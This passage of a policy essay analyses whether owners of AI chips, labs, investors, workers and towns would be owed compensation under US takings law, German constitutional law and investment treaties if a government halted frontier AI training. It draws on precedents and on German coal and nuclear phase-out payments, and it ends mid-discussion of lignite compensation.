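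A government would presumably compare training a dangerous model to running that plant. Under *Lucas*, however, a declaration by Congress would not be enough. The government would have to show that a court could already have stopped the activity as a nuisance, given the harm it threatened, its social value and how easily anyone could avoid the harm. Scalia allowed that new knowledge can turn a permissible use into a nuisance, so evidence about what frontier models do could matter a great deal.

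A more basic problem for chip owners is that chips are personal property, not land. Scalia wrote that an owner of personal property "ought to be aware" that new regulation might make it worthless, at least if its only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale. He cited *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), in which the Court found no taking when traders in Native American artifacts could no longer sell pieces containing the feathers of protected birds, even pieces they had acquired legally. The traders could still keep the artifacts or charge people to see them.

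A company that rents out chips could argue that renting isn't selling. But a training ban would still let it rent the chips for inference, so it couldn't show a total loss. The data-center building is real property, but it would also have other uses.

Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on its H20 chips in 2025, and the government paid it no compensation. Its position was much like that of the artifact traders, because it still owned the chips and could sell them outside China. It had also built them for a market that the government was already restricting, whereas labs have never needed a federal license to train a model in the United States.

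### Weighing the loss, the expectations and the purpose

Courts would therefore decide most claims under the balancing test from *Penn Central* (1978). The owners of New York's Grand Central Terminal wanted to build a fifty-story office building on top of it, and the city refused because the station was a landmark. The Supreme Court considered the economic impact, the owners' reasonable investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. The owners lost, partly because the Court looked at the whole property and not just the space above the roof.

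A cloud company would likewise have trouble claiming that a ban had taken the "training use" of its chips. In the valuation example, it loses about 40% of what the chips would have earned. The Supreme Court has upheld land-use rules that cut a property's value by 75%, and even by more than 90%, with no payment to the owner. Labs would lose a larger share of their value, but most of that loss would be profits from models they had not yet trained. In *Andrus*, the Court called lost future profits "a slender reed" for a takings claim.

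The Barnwell plant is the best precedent on expectations. The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed in 1988, gives the winning side's account. Allied-General began building the plant in 1971 with a construction permit, and the regulator let the builders continue "at their own risk" during an environmental review. In 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely because foreign governments might use the plutonium for weapons. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but Allied-General sued for compensation instead of pursuing its license.

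The Federal Circuit rejected the claim because Allied-General had always known that it would need an operating license, which the government could refuse for security reasons, and because nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public.

Only the second ground would help a government defend an AI halt today. Labs built their businesses without needing a license, so they could reasonably say they expected to keep training. Even that ground is weaker than it was in 1988, because the Supreme Court later ruled in *Lucas* that a total loss of land's value isn't excused just because a legislature has called the use harmful. A government that wanted to limit its liability could require licenses for large training runs years before it ordered any halt. Anyone who bought in after licensing began would find it hard to argue that they hadn't expected a halt.

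Allied-General also complained that officials had encouraged it to build. The court answered that encouragement isn't a promise. Labs that cited speeches urging them to win the AI race would get the same answer. But in *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking contractual promises to savings banks when Congress changed the banking rules. A company with a signed federal agreement allowing it to train on a particular site might have a better claim for breach of contract than under the Takings Clause.

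The character of the action mostly favors the government. When Kansas banned alcohol, Peter Mugler's brewery fell in value from $10,000 to about $2,500. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a ban on using property in ways that injure public health, morals or safety is not a taking. The government also won a case over a temporary industry shutdown. In 1942 it ordered nonessential gold mines to close, and in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) the Court found no taking because the government had never occupied or used the mines. That order was made in wartime, so the case is a weaker precedent for a peacetime halt.

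The labs' best reply is that a halt would unfairly make a handful of companies pay for everyone's safety. Courts have long said that the Takings Clause exists to stop the government from making a few people carry a burden that belongs to the public. But Mugler lost his case even though he could have made much the same argument about Kansas brewers.

### Why a temporary halt is harder to challenge

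In the early 1980s, a regional agency halted building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked on a plan to protect the lake. The landowners argued that they had lost all use of their land during the ban and that *Lucas* therefore entitled them to payment. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002). *Temporary Moratoria and Regulatory Takings Jurisprudence After Tahoe-Sierra* (Firestone, 2003) explains that the Court counted the property's future as part of the whole property, so land under a temporary ban still has value because its owner will be able to use it later.

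An owner can't win just by showing that a rule blocked all use of the property for two or three years. Courts instead apply the *Penn Central* test, where the length of the restriction is one factor among several. The majority suggested that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but Firestone notes that a restriction of more than six years in an earlier California case was not a taking. The Court also said that some Tahoe owners might have won if they had sued over their own lots instead of challenging the moratorium in general.

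This reasoning suits chips poorly because they lose value in storage. If rents decline 23% a year, a chip stored for 32 months will rent for about half as much when it comes out. If the government orders owners to switch off chips with four years of life left and keeps the order in force for five, they recover nothing. In *Tahoe-Sierra*, the Ninth Circuit said it might find an automatic taking if a ban lasted long enough to wipe out all the present value of future use. The Supreme Court upheld the Ninth Circuit's ruling but left that question open. Arguing that a ban has wiped out all present value is probably a chip owner's best case against a full shutdown, but it is nearly useless against a ban that permits inference.

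Data-center moratoriums may produce the first modern rulings. In May 2026, officials in Hill County, Texas, voted 3–2 to stop new data-center construction in unincorporated areas for a year. The developer RCM Hill then sued for $100 million, saying the moratorium made its rights to buy 800 acres worthless. It claims an automatic taking and, failing that, a taking under *Penn Central* (K&L Gates, *Machines Fight Back*, 2026).

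The claim that the moratorium is automatically a taking looks weak after *Tahoe-Sierra*, since it lasts only a year. K&L Gates thinks the developer's strongest argument may be that Texas counties have no power to impose a moratorium. A ruling against a county on that point would not settle anything about a halt ordered by Congress. *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development*, a guide to such disputes, suggests that takings arguments are stronger when officials keep extending a moratorium or apply it selectively. An AI halt that Congress renewed every year would be open to the objection about repeated extensions.

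### Goods that become illegal to own

The bump-stock cases arose after the government ordered people to give up things they had bought legally. A bump stock makes a semiautomatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun. After a gunman used them in a 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, the Justice Department reclassified bump stocks as machine guns and told owners to destroy them or hand them in.

Bump stock owners sued for compensation and lost. The Court of Federal Claims reasoned in 2019 that removing dangerous goods isn't a "public use", according to the Federalist Society's *Federal Government Orders Surrender of Personal Property Under Its Police Power*. Bloomberg Law's *Department of Justice Bump Stock Regulation Beats Takings Claim* (2021) reports that the Federal Circuit also ruled against the owners on appeal in 2021, but because it saw no established property right, since federal machine-gun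 law already limited ownership. Judge Wallach agreed with the result but would have relied instead on the government's power to protect the public. Fed Circuit Blog (2021) quotes his concern that the majority had gone too far.

The majority's reason no longer held after the Supreme Court ruled in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) that bump stocks aren't machine guns. On 5 June 2026 the Court of Federal Claims let the revived takings claim go forward while related appeals continue, as Midpage summarizes. The order to destroy the devices could be a physical taking, according to Inverse Condemnation's report on the ruling, *CFC* (2026).

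This helps chip owners, although the bump stock owners haven't yet won any money. No law limited possession of AI chips when companies bought them, so a government that ordered their destruction could not use the 2021 argument. It would have to argue instead that the chips were dangerous. The Supreme Court accepted that defense in *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), after Virginia had ordered owners to cut down diseased cedars that threatened nearby apple orchards. That precedent is harder to apply to a chip running an approved model.

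### How the tests apply to four halt measures

A **ban on large training runs** would probably cost the government nothing in court, for the reasons already given.

**Compulsory inspection** could count as a taking because it gives inspectors access to private property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organizers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court made an exception for health and safety inspections that are a condition of a license or permit. A government could use that exception by licensing large chip clusters, but *Horne* limits it. In that case, the Court refused to treat selling raisins as a privilege that the government could grant in exchange for growers' property. It contrasted this with a permit to sell hazardous pesticides, which it considered a real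 benefit. Lawyers would dispute whether running a data center is more like selling raisins or selling pesticides.

Inspectors could also learn trade secrets, such as how a lab trains its models. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, notes that the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A lab would have little to claim if inspectors kept the information confidential, but publishing it would permanently end the secret's legal protection. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have forced tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients. One judge in the majority considered this a total loss of the companies' property, while the other thought that the total-loss rule covers only land and relied on *Penn Central* instead.

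Musser recommends giving companies a way to claim compensation, such as the arbitration that the *Monsanto* statute provided. Courts would then be less likely to strike down the whole law. That seems sensible for a halt too, because the government could continue inspections while arbitrators decided how much a leak had cost.

**Compulsory relocation** is the hardest of the four to predict. The draft treaty published by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, would let large data centers stay where they are but might make owners of smaller clusters move their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely. The drafters don't think this is too onerous, since cloud customers already work that way. But cloud customers chose that arrangement, and the owner of a relocated cluster would lose physical possession of it. Even if a court called that a taking,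 the payment might be modest, because an owner who could still use the chips would mainly have to pay for moving and hosting them and lose some working time.

**Seizure or destruction** would carry the greatest legal risk. If officials keep the chips or sell them, *Horne* applies and the government owes their market value. If officials destroy the chips, the government could cite *Miller* or *United States v. Caltex* (1952). In *Caltex*, the Supreme Court required no payment for oil depots in Manila that the Army blew up to keep them from advancing Japanese forces. An emergency is easier to prove in wartime than in a planned program to scrap chips over several years.

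| Measure | Likely outcome in the US | Owner's strongest argument | Government's strongest argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | No payment in most cases | A few companies are paying for everyone's safety, and they needed no license when they invested | Owners keep their chips and can use them for inference |
| Compulsory inspection | No payment for entry; possible payment if trade secrets leak | Owners lose the right to keep strangers out | Safety inspections are a normal condition of a license |
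| Compulsory relocation | Uncertain; any award probably small | The owner loses physical possession | The owner keeps title and remote use |
| Seizure | Market value | The government has the chips, as it had the raisins | The owner broke the ban and forfeited them |
| Destruction | Uncertain, with a serious risk of full payment | The chips were legal when the owner bought them, and nothing is left | The chips were an immediate danger to the public |

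### Germany's middle way

Under US law an owner usually gets either full compensation or none. German courts can also require partial compensation, and the country's nuclear companies relied on this after the government closed their plants.

A 2002 law gave each German nuclear plant a fixed amount of electricity it could still produce. In late 2010 the government extended the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it reversed the extension and set closing dates, the last in 2022, and the companies sued.

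In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the closure. It found no expropriation, because the state had not acquired the plants. But a limit on the use of property must be proportionate, and the court held that this one was too harsh in two respects without compensation. RWE and Vattenfall could no longer produce all the electricity that the 2002 law had allotted them. Some companies had also invested in their plants between October 2010 and March 2011 because they trusted the extension. The court required no compensation for the extra years themselves, which the companies had gained only months earlier.

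Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018. The court ruled in 2020 that the law had never taken effect and would have been inadequate anyway. In March 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion, of which Vattenfall received €1.425 billion and RWE €880 million. Press reports had put the companies' possible claims as high as €19 billion.

The German approach would give AI companies more than US law does, but only where the state had encouraged them to invest. A firm would resemble the companies that relied on the extension if it built a European data center under a program that expressly supported frontier training and then faced a ban a few months later, but not if it had simply expected the market to keep growing. The builders of the Barnwell plant, who received no compensation after following official encouragement, might have done better in Germany if a statute had backed that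 encouragement.

### Why a foreign investor might win

Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, which gave it a second route to compensation. In 2012 it took Germany to international arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty for about €4.7 billion, and it dropped the case as part of the 2021 settlement. Its large share of the money doesn't prove that the treaty claim helped, because Vattenfall had a great deal of unused electricity, but Germany did face the possibility of a much larger award. The EU's highest court has since ruled that investors from one member state can't use the treaty against another.

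Thousands of investment treaties offer similar rights. They usually forbid expropriation without payment and promise "fair and equitable treatment", which can protect an investor's legitimate expectations even when the government has taken no property. Many treaties cover shares, loans and contracts as well as physical assets. A foreign shareholder in a data center might therefore have a claim of its own, while an American shareholder would have to rely on the company to bring one. Arbitrators outside the domestic courts decide the case, and a government can't defend itself by showing that it followed its own constitution. For these reasons, K&L Gates advises foreign investors in US data centers to check whether a treaty protects them.

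Foreign investors still often lose treaty claims. Uruguay required health warnings covering 80% of every cigarette pack and allowed only one version of each brand. Philip Morris brought a claim under Uruguay's treaty with Switzerland, where the company had its international headquarters. In 2016 the arbitrators rejected the claim and ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million toward Uruguay's legal costs. They held that a state may protect public health without paying compensation if it acts in good faith, doesn't discriminate and keeps its measures proportionate. The company had also kept most of its business.

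A training ban that applied equally to domestic and foreign firms would have a good chance of being upheld under that standard. But Uruguay could cite decades of research on smoking and support from the World Health Organization, whereas experts still disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. Arbitrators would also be suspicious if a government halted foreign labs and let domestic ones continue.

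Many of the largest foreign investors in American AI couldn't bring such a claim directly. Japan (home of SoftBank), Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates have no treaty that lets their investors take the United States to arbitration. South Korean companies can do so under their country's trade agreement with the United States. An investor without that right could hold its stake through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty, but it would have to set this up early. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after Australia had announced plain cigarette packs, and in 2015 arbitrators threw out its claim as an abuse of the treaty. An AI investor who restructured now might face the same objection, because the heads of leading labs have already called publicly for a slowdown.

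Governments that agreed on an international halt could remove much of this risk by stating in the agreement that measures to enforce it do not breach the investment treaties among them. Investors from countries outside the agreement would keep their claims.

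## Deciding who should be paid beyond the legal minimum

The US government could order a training ban, pay almost nobody and probably win in court. Legislators would have to decide whether it should pay people anyway. Scholars have argued about such payments since the 1960s, mostly in relation to highways, zoning and tax reform. Michelman (1967), in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, thought that courts could never decide well on their own who should be compensated, and that legislatures had been neglecting their share of the task.

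### The cost of not paying

Michelman, a law professor, compared three quantities. The efficiency gain is what winners would pay to get a measure, minus what losers would demand to accept it. Demoralization costs are the harm done by refusing compensation. They include the distress of losers and their sympathizers, and the output society loses later because people who fear the same treatment work and invest less. Settlement costs are the time, effort and resources needed to settle claims, excluding the payments themselves, which are transfers.

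On this reasoning, a government should pay when demoralization costs exceed settlement costs, and should drop the measure if even the lower of the two exceeds the efficiency gain. Suppose a halt has an efficiency gain of $500 billion, and refusing to pay workers would cause $20 billion of demoralization (the figures are invented). Officials should pay the workers if settling their claims would cost $2 billion in administration. They should not pay 100 million small shareholders if settling with them would cost $30 billion and prevent only $10 billion of demoralization.

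Demoralization can't be measured directly, because claimants may not know how resentful they will be and have reason to exaggerate, so Michelman looked at the circumstances of the loss. A claim is stronger if the loss is large, unusual and easy to measure, and if the claimant gets little in return and had little political influence. It is also stronger if the value of the policy is in doubt, as it would be with an AI halt. This approach assumes that people resent deliberate harm by a majority more than bad luck, but Michelman offered no data to support that assumption.

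Michelman also proposed a fairness test, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls. Refusing to pay is fair if the loser should be able to see that consistently refusing in such cases exposes people like him to less risk in the long run than consistently paying would. An investor with shares in hundreds of companies could accept that, because he also gains from good projects that compensation bills would have stopped, but a technician who loses two years' pay probably couldn't. Michelman's own example of a clear case for payment was the owner of a small hunting and fishing camp who had to close it when officials banned travel across the surrounding wilderness.

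### Why a promise to pay can increase the losses

The main economic argument against compensation is that people who expect it invest too much. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), Kaplow argued that uncertainty about government policy is in many respects like any other business risk. Nobody compensates a company when customers' tastes change. In *Transition Policy* (2003), Kaplow explained that a government that pays for flood damage encourages people to build on flood plains, because they keep the profits from dry years while taxpayers cover the flood losses. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will cover the loss.

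Suppose a company is considering a data center that will gain $2 billion if no halt comes and lose $6 billion if one does, and the chance of a halt is 30%. Its expected value is

without compensation: 0.7 × $2 billion − 0.3 × $6 billion = −$0.4 billion;

with full compensation: 0.7 × $2 billion − 0.3 × $0 = +$1.4 billion.

The company builds only because of the promise. Its expected gain is $1.4 billion and the expected cost to taxpayers is $1.8 billion, so society has an expected net loss of $0.4 billion.

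Partial payment weakens the incentive to build. If the government covers a share c of the loss, the project is worth −$0.4 billion + c × $1.8 billion to the company, so the company will still build it if c is above about 22%.

| Share of the loss the government pays | Expected value to the company | Chance of a halt below which it would build |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$0.4 billion | 25% |
| 20% | −$0.04 billion | 29% |
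| 50% | +$0.5 billion | 40% |
| 100% | +$1.4 billion | 100% |

A 20% payment doesn't change the decision in this case, but it would still cause some bad investments. If the chance of a halt were 27%, the company would build the same data center even though it would be a net loss for society.

Private insurance would protect the company without this distortion. A fair premium to cover the $6 billion loss would be $1.8 billion. The company would then be insured against a halt, but its expected value would still be −$0.4 billion, so it wouldn't build. For the same reason, Kaplow thinks that when owners fail to insure themselves, requiring them to buy fairly priced insurance has an advantage over compensating them for free.

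*The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) similarly concludes that if the government's decision to take a site doesn't depend on how the owner uses it, paying nothing is efficient and full compensation isn't. *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* (Miceli, 2007) disputes this with a model in which the compensation rule doesn't affect investment. But the landowners in that model authorize the government's purchases, whereas data-center owners wouldn't be the ones authorizing a halt.

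It's also unclear how much moral hazard matters in practice. *Uncompensated Takings*, a law review article defending compensation, points out that opponents of compensation offer few real examples of moral hazard. Landowners can rarely tell a 15% risk of losing their property from a 25% risk, and those who expect to lose a site would usually rather build elsewhere than build twice.

The second point doesn't apply to AI, because a national halt would cover every site in the country, but the first does. The data center in the example is a good investment if the chance of a halt is 20% and a bad one if it is 30%, but nobody can estimate the chance that precisely. Still, cloud companies employ analysts to study political risk and can delay or shrink a project in response. A promise of full compensation would remove their reason to do so.

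### Cutoff dates and the rush to beat them

Compensation can't affect the decision to build a data center that already exists, so the government can set a cutoff date and pay only for investments made before it. A company considering the example project the day after the cutoff would again expect to lose $0.4 billion, so it wouldn't build.

This works only if the cutoff date has already passed when investors hear about it. Suppose the government announces in January that projects begun by the end of June will qualify. The data center is worth $1.4 billion to a company that starts in June and minus $0.4 billion to one that starts in July. If the announcement led companies to start 20 such projects just to qualify, taxpayers could expect to pay $36 billion, and the expected loss to society would be $8 billion. Kaplow describes the same effect when investors hurry to qualify for the old treatment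 before a delayed reform takes effect.

The government should set the cutoff for eligibility no later than the day it first publishes the proposal, and limit claims to money spent by then. Otherwise, a company could fence a site and start clearing it the day before the cutoff, then claim for a $50 billion campus.

Even a well-chosen cutoff has a drawback, because it shapes what investors expect later. Kaplow warns that people eventually ignore a government's promise if the government consistently does something else. Companies that saw earlier investors paid after an AI halt might expect the same after the next restriction.

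Governments often protect existing investments by exempting them from a new rule, which lawyers call grandfathering. Exempting labs from a halt would be worse than compensating them in cash, because an exempt lab would go on training. If the exemption covered every run already under way, labs would also hurry to start new ones before the halt took effect. In *Retroactivity Revisited*, Graetz often prefers phasing in or delaying a change over grandfathering when losses are large. But Graetz was writing about taxes, where a year's delay mostly costs revenue, while delaying a halt prolongs whatever danger justified it.

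### Reasons to pay anyway

Kaplow's argument works best for those who can spread their risks. A large company's losses are spread across many shareholders, most of whom own other assets. A technician can't diversify across careers, and ordinary insurers don't sell coverage against a halt. Kaplow groups local governments with diversified firms, but that is hard to accept for a county as dependent on data centers as Loudoun.

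Private insurers would also struggle with a halt, because every policyholder would claim at once. *Uncompensated Takings* notes that a government can spread losses over all taxpayers and, unlike an insurer, can raise taxes to meet its bills. That is a good argument for public cover, though it doesn't show that the cover should be free.

Another argument for paying is that officials may regulate carelessly if other people bear the cost. Blume and colleagues allowed for this "fiscal illusion" and thought additional compensation might be needed to correct it. There is some evidence that having to pay restrains governments. Kaplow cites a finding that federal highway funding tended to shift toward states with lower compensation requirements.

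But as Kaplow also points out, governments don't collect the benefits of their policies either. A treasury that had to find trillions of dollars for shareholders would receive nothing for preventing a catastrophe, so it might reject a halt that was well worth the cost. AI companies can also make politicians notice their losses even if the government doesn't have to compensate them. Publishing an independent estimate of those losses before the vote would inform legislators much more cheaply than compensation would.

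Finally, payment can buy consent. Taxi owners who paid a lot for their licenses will resist deregulation less if they get some of the money back. But according to Kaplow, the money may go to the losers with the most influence. Companies that expect payment whenever they lose a privilege also have more reason to lobby for privileges.

### Lawful investment and imposed risk

AI companies can fairly say that they broke no law and that officials urged them to build, so it seems unfair to change the rules and make them bear the cost.

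Graetz calls arguments of this kind circular, because investors have a right to rely on the present law only if they were entitled to expect that it wouldn't change, and everyone knows that legislatures change laws. He would look mainly at the size of the loss. His objection is convincing against a company that only hoped training would stay legal, but less so where officials negotiated a particular project and knew more about the government's plans than the investor did. Refusing to pay in that case would make the next company less willing to trust an official invitation, which is one of the harms Michelman had in mind.

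Labs could also use the argument in *Uncompensated Takings* that, other things being equal, the community owes more to people whose losses produce the benefit. Drafted soldiers' service provides a country's defense, for example, but when a new expressway draws customers away from shops on the old road, the shops' losses don't make anyone's journey faster. By that reasoning, a lab would have a better claim than an electrician who loses wages, because stopping the lab's training makes people safer and her loss doesn't. But the article applies its argument only to the taking of tangible property, and other things aren't equal if the lab created the danger.

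Some people would go further and say that the labs owe the public money. If training exposes everyone to a small risk of death, the lab keeps the profit and the rest of the world carries the risk without having agreed to it. Nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the lab would have to pay in advance. US agencies generally value a statistical life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. If a training run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 340 million Americans, the charge would be

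340 million × $10 million × 1/100,000 = $34 billion,

about twice OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025. Kaplow's reasoning gives this some support. When a product was dangerous all along and the regulator has only just found out, he thinks it can be efficient to make the producer pay for past harm too, because companies that expect such a bill will look for hazards earlier.

Nobody can measure the risk of a single training run. If it were 1 in 10 million, the charge for it would be $340 million. Past runs haven't caused a catastrophe, so there is no harm of that kind to bill for. Labs have also given users benefits worth more than the users paid, and Kaplow insists on treating gains and losses alike.

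These objections make it hard to justify charging labs, but they don't justify compensating labs for the profits they expected from more dangerous models. *An Economic Analysis of Takings* (Hermalin, 1995) found that a fully efficient rule bases compensation on what society gains from taking the property. That rule makes sense for land taken to build a road, but applied to labs, it would pay the most to whichever lab had built the most dangerous system, because society would gain the most from halting it.

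### Testing each claim

These arguments suggest four tests: whether claimants could foresee a halt, whether they could spread the risk, whether they helped create the danger, and how badly the halt would hurt them. Foresight and risk-spreading matter mainly because of moral hazard, and severity matters because of demoralization and fairness.

| Claimant | Could foresee a halt? | Could spread the risk? | Helped create the danger? | Severity of the loss | Case for payment |
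|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Yes; some of their leaders called for a slowdown | Partly, through outside investors | Yes | Potentially most of their value | Weak |
| Chip makers and cloud owners | Increasingly since 2023 | Yes, if many people own their shares | They supplied the means | Large, but chips have other uses | Weak without a specific government commitment |
| Lenders | Yes, and they could charge for the risk | Mostly | They financed it | Often partial | Weak |
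| Diversified shareholders | Yes | Yes | Very little | Moderate | Weak |
| AI researchers | Yes | Poorly | Yes | Severe under a research ban, but many are rich | Moderate, with a cap |
| Builders and technicians | Hardly | No | No | From weeks to years of pay | Strong |
| Dependent towns | Partly | Poorly | No | Cuts to schools and services | Strong for a limited time |
| Electricity customers | No | They had no choice of utility | No | Small for each household | Strong, but data-center owners should pay first |

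Whether someone should be paid beyond the legal minimum also depends on when they invested, because that affects whether they could have foreseen a training halt. A company that bought chips in 2022 could hardly have foreseen one, but Anthropic's new shareholders could.

Paying workers creates some moral hazard too, since a promise of support might draw more electricians into data-center work. The effect is probably small if the payment replaces only part of their wages for a limited time. Towns are a harder case, because officials who expect compensation have less reason to save. Payments to towns should therefore cover only a share of the lost revenue for a few years and should not penalize a local government that built up a reserve.

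### What society could afford

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, provides a benchmark for the total. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year of US output per person. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%.

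In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Jones gives no weight to future generations in this calculation. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That is about $4.9 trillion a year for the US, where 1% of output is more than $310 billion, according to an interview with Jones by Gilson (2026).

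The result is very sensitive to the assumptions. Spending nothing is best when

effectiveness × years × value of the removable risk < 1,

where effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that one year's output would eliminate, and the last term is a multiple of yearly output per person. In the main example the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3, and Jones would spend nothing. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average was 8.1% of output. The best amount was zero in 33% of them and at least 1% of output in 65%.

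Jones estimated the value of spending on safety, not of a halt, but the same value of life gives a rough ceiling for what a halt could be worth. Permanently lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth $34 trillion to Americans, and lowering it by a tenth of a point $3.4 trillion. A halt that only postponed a 1% risk by five years would be worth much less. If 40 more years of life are worth $10 million, five years are worth $1.25 million, and a 1% chance of saving them is worth $12,500 per person, or about $4 trillion in all. A government would have to weigh that value against the benefits of AI that a halt would delay, including medicines. An earlier paper by Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI greatly reduced deaths from other causes. *The AI Dilemma*, an essay extending that model, adds the option of a pause for safety work and finds a weaker case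 for accepting high risks.

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger but questions Jones's benchmark, which values extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Governments don't act as if they agree with that valuation. Chevalier calculates that US spending on asteroid defense implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now. This may mean that people care less about extinction than the sum implies, or only that they find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Chevalier also expects countries to leave the spending to others, since everyone benefits from a safer world whether or not they paid. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, side with Jones on the main point and argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies much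 more spending on catastrophic risks, without any appeal to the far future.

Even if safety is worth a great deal, it doesn't follow that anyone should be compensated. The value of the added safety has to cover the resources a halt wastes and the cost of raising and distributing the money, but not the payments themselves, which are transfers. Suppose every dollar of tax costs the economy another 30 cents by discouraging work and investment (an illustrative figure). Paying shareholders the $20 trillion that McCluskey expects them to lose would then cost society $6 trillion, more than the $3.4 trillion value of lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Paying 100,000 technicians for their lifetime losses in a deep recession would take $26 billion and cost society about $8 billion, less than the $340 billion that the same reduction in risk would be worth even at a tenth of Jones's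 value of life.

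## Setting a price for closure: lessons from fossil fuels

Once a government has decided whom to pay, it must decide how much. Germany has had to do this for almost all its coal plants. A 2020 law set 2038 as the last year for coal power and compensated plant owners. Owners of hard coal plants bid against each other for compensation in auctions. Owners of large plants that burn lignite, a soft, dirty coal from neighboring mines, negotiated a total of €4.35 billion. The plan came from a commission of companies, unions, environmental groups and coal regions, which wanted to avoid lawsuits like those over the nuclear closures.

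### Auctions for hard coal

Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, held seven reverse auctions between 2020 and 2023. *Coal Phase-Out in Germany* (Scott, Ngo Thuy et al., 2022) explains how they worked. For most rounds, the regulator compared the coal capacity still running with the legal limit for a given year, left out plants that were closing anyway, and offered to buy out the difference. Owners of hard coal plants and small lignite plants could submit sealed bids in euros per megawatt, up to a price ceiling that fell over time. Plants in southern Germany couldn't enter the first round because the grid there depended on them, and owners who took a separate bonus for replacing a coal-fired heat and power plant couldn't bid at all.

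The regulator ranked bids by price per ton of carbon dioxide, dividing each bid by the amount the plant had emitted per megawatt in an average recent year. Suppose one owner asks for €100,000 per megawatt and its plant emits 5,000 tons per megawatt a year, while another asks for €60,000 and its plant emits 2,000 tons. The first bid costs €20 per ton and the second €30, so the first wins even though its owner asked for more. Each winner received the amount it had bid.

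| Round | Ceiling per MW | Sought (MW) | Bought out (MW) | Price paid per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | €165,000 | 4,000 | 4,788 | €66,259 on average |
| 2 (2021) | €155,000 | 1,500 | 1,514 | €0 to €59,000 |
| 3 (2021) | €155,000 | 2,480 | 2,132 | €102,799 on average |
| 4 (2021) | €116,000 | 433 | 533 | €75,000 to €116,000 |
| 5 (2022) | €107,000 | 1,223 | 1,016 | €45,000 on average |
| 6 (2022) | €98,000 | about 700 | 472 | €98,000 |
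| 7 (2023) | €89,000 | 542 | 280 | €45,000 to €85,200 |

These prices imply a total of roughly €0.7 billion to €0.8 billion for 10.7 gigawatts, or €63,000 to €75,000 per megawatt.

The price depended heavily on competition. In the first round, owners offered far more capacity than the regulator wanted, and the average winning bid was only 40% of the ceiling, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020). The third round attracted too few bids, and Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) notes that even the highest bidders were successful for the first time. The average price rose by more than half. In the sixth round, the only eligible bidder received the legal maximum of €98,000 per megawatt, as TXF's *Germany holds sixth coal-exit tender* (2022) reports. Europe was then in an energy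 crisis, and Wettengel's *Germany continues coal exit auctions amid energy crisis* (2022) notes that the government was trying to keep other coal plants running. Owners who could sell electricity at crisis prices had little reason to close their plants for that amount.

From the fifth round on, if bids fell short, the regulator could also order the oldest plants to stop burning coal and pay their owners nothing. The fifth round did fall short, but Enerdata puts the average price at only €45,000. The threat of an order without compensation may have kept bids low, although six winning bids are too few to prove it. After the last round, the regulator issued such an order to a plant of nearly 780 megawatts owned by the utility EnBW. Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023) confirms that owners of the remaining hard coal plants will get no compensation either.

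The auctions had several flaws, most of which Scott and colleagues identify:

- Ranking by emissions per megawatt favored plants that ran for many hours, and those were often the newest. Two units at Moorburg, near Hamburg, won in the first round only five years after they opened. Older plants that polluted more per unit of electricity then ran for longer to replace them.
- Some owners may have kept loss-making plants open between 2018 and 2020 in the hope of being paid to close them. Keeping an idle plant ready cost about €30,000 to €50,000 per megawatt a year, less than many winning bids.
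- Each closure made electricity scarcer and the remaining coal plants more valuable, so their owners had less reason to bid.
- Winners had to stop burning coal but could convert their plants to gas or biomass. Some therefore collected the payment and kept a working power plant.

### The negotiated price for lignite

Germany didn't use an auction to set the price of closing its large lignite plants, because two companies, RWE and LEAG, owned 90% of the capacity. Their plants also depended on particular mines, and mining plans take years to change. The government agreed to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion.

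It withheld the formula behind these sums until Greenpeace filed an information request, according to Clean Energy Wire's *NGOs obtain govt calculations for coal exit compensations*. Greenpeace then commissioned a review from the energy think tank Ember. Jones and Brown (2021), in *Analysis of German lignite compensation*, reconstructed the calculation:

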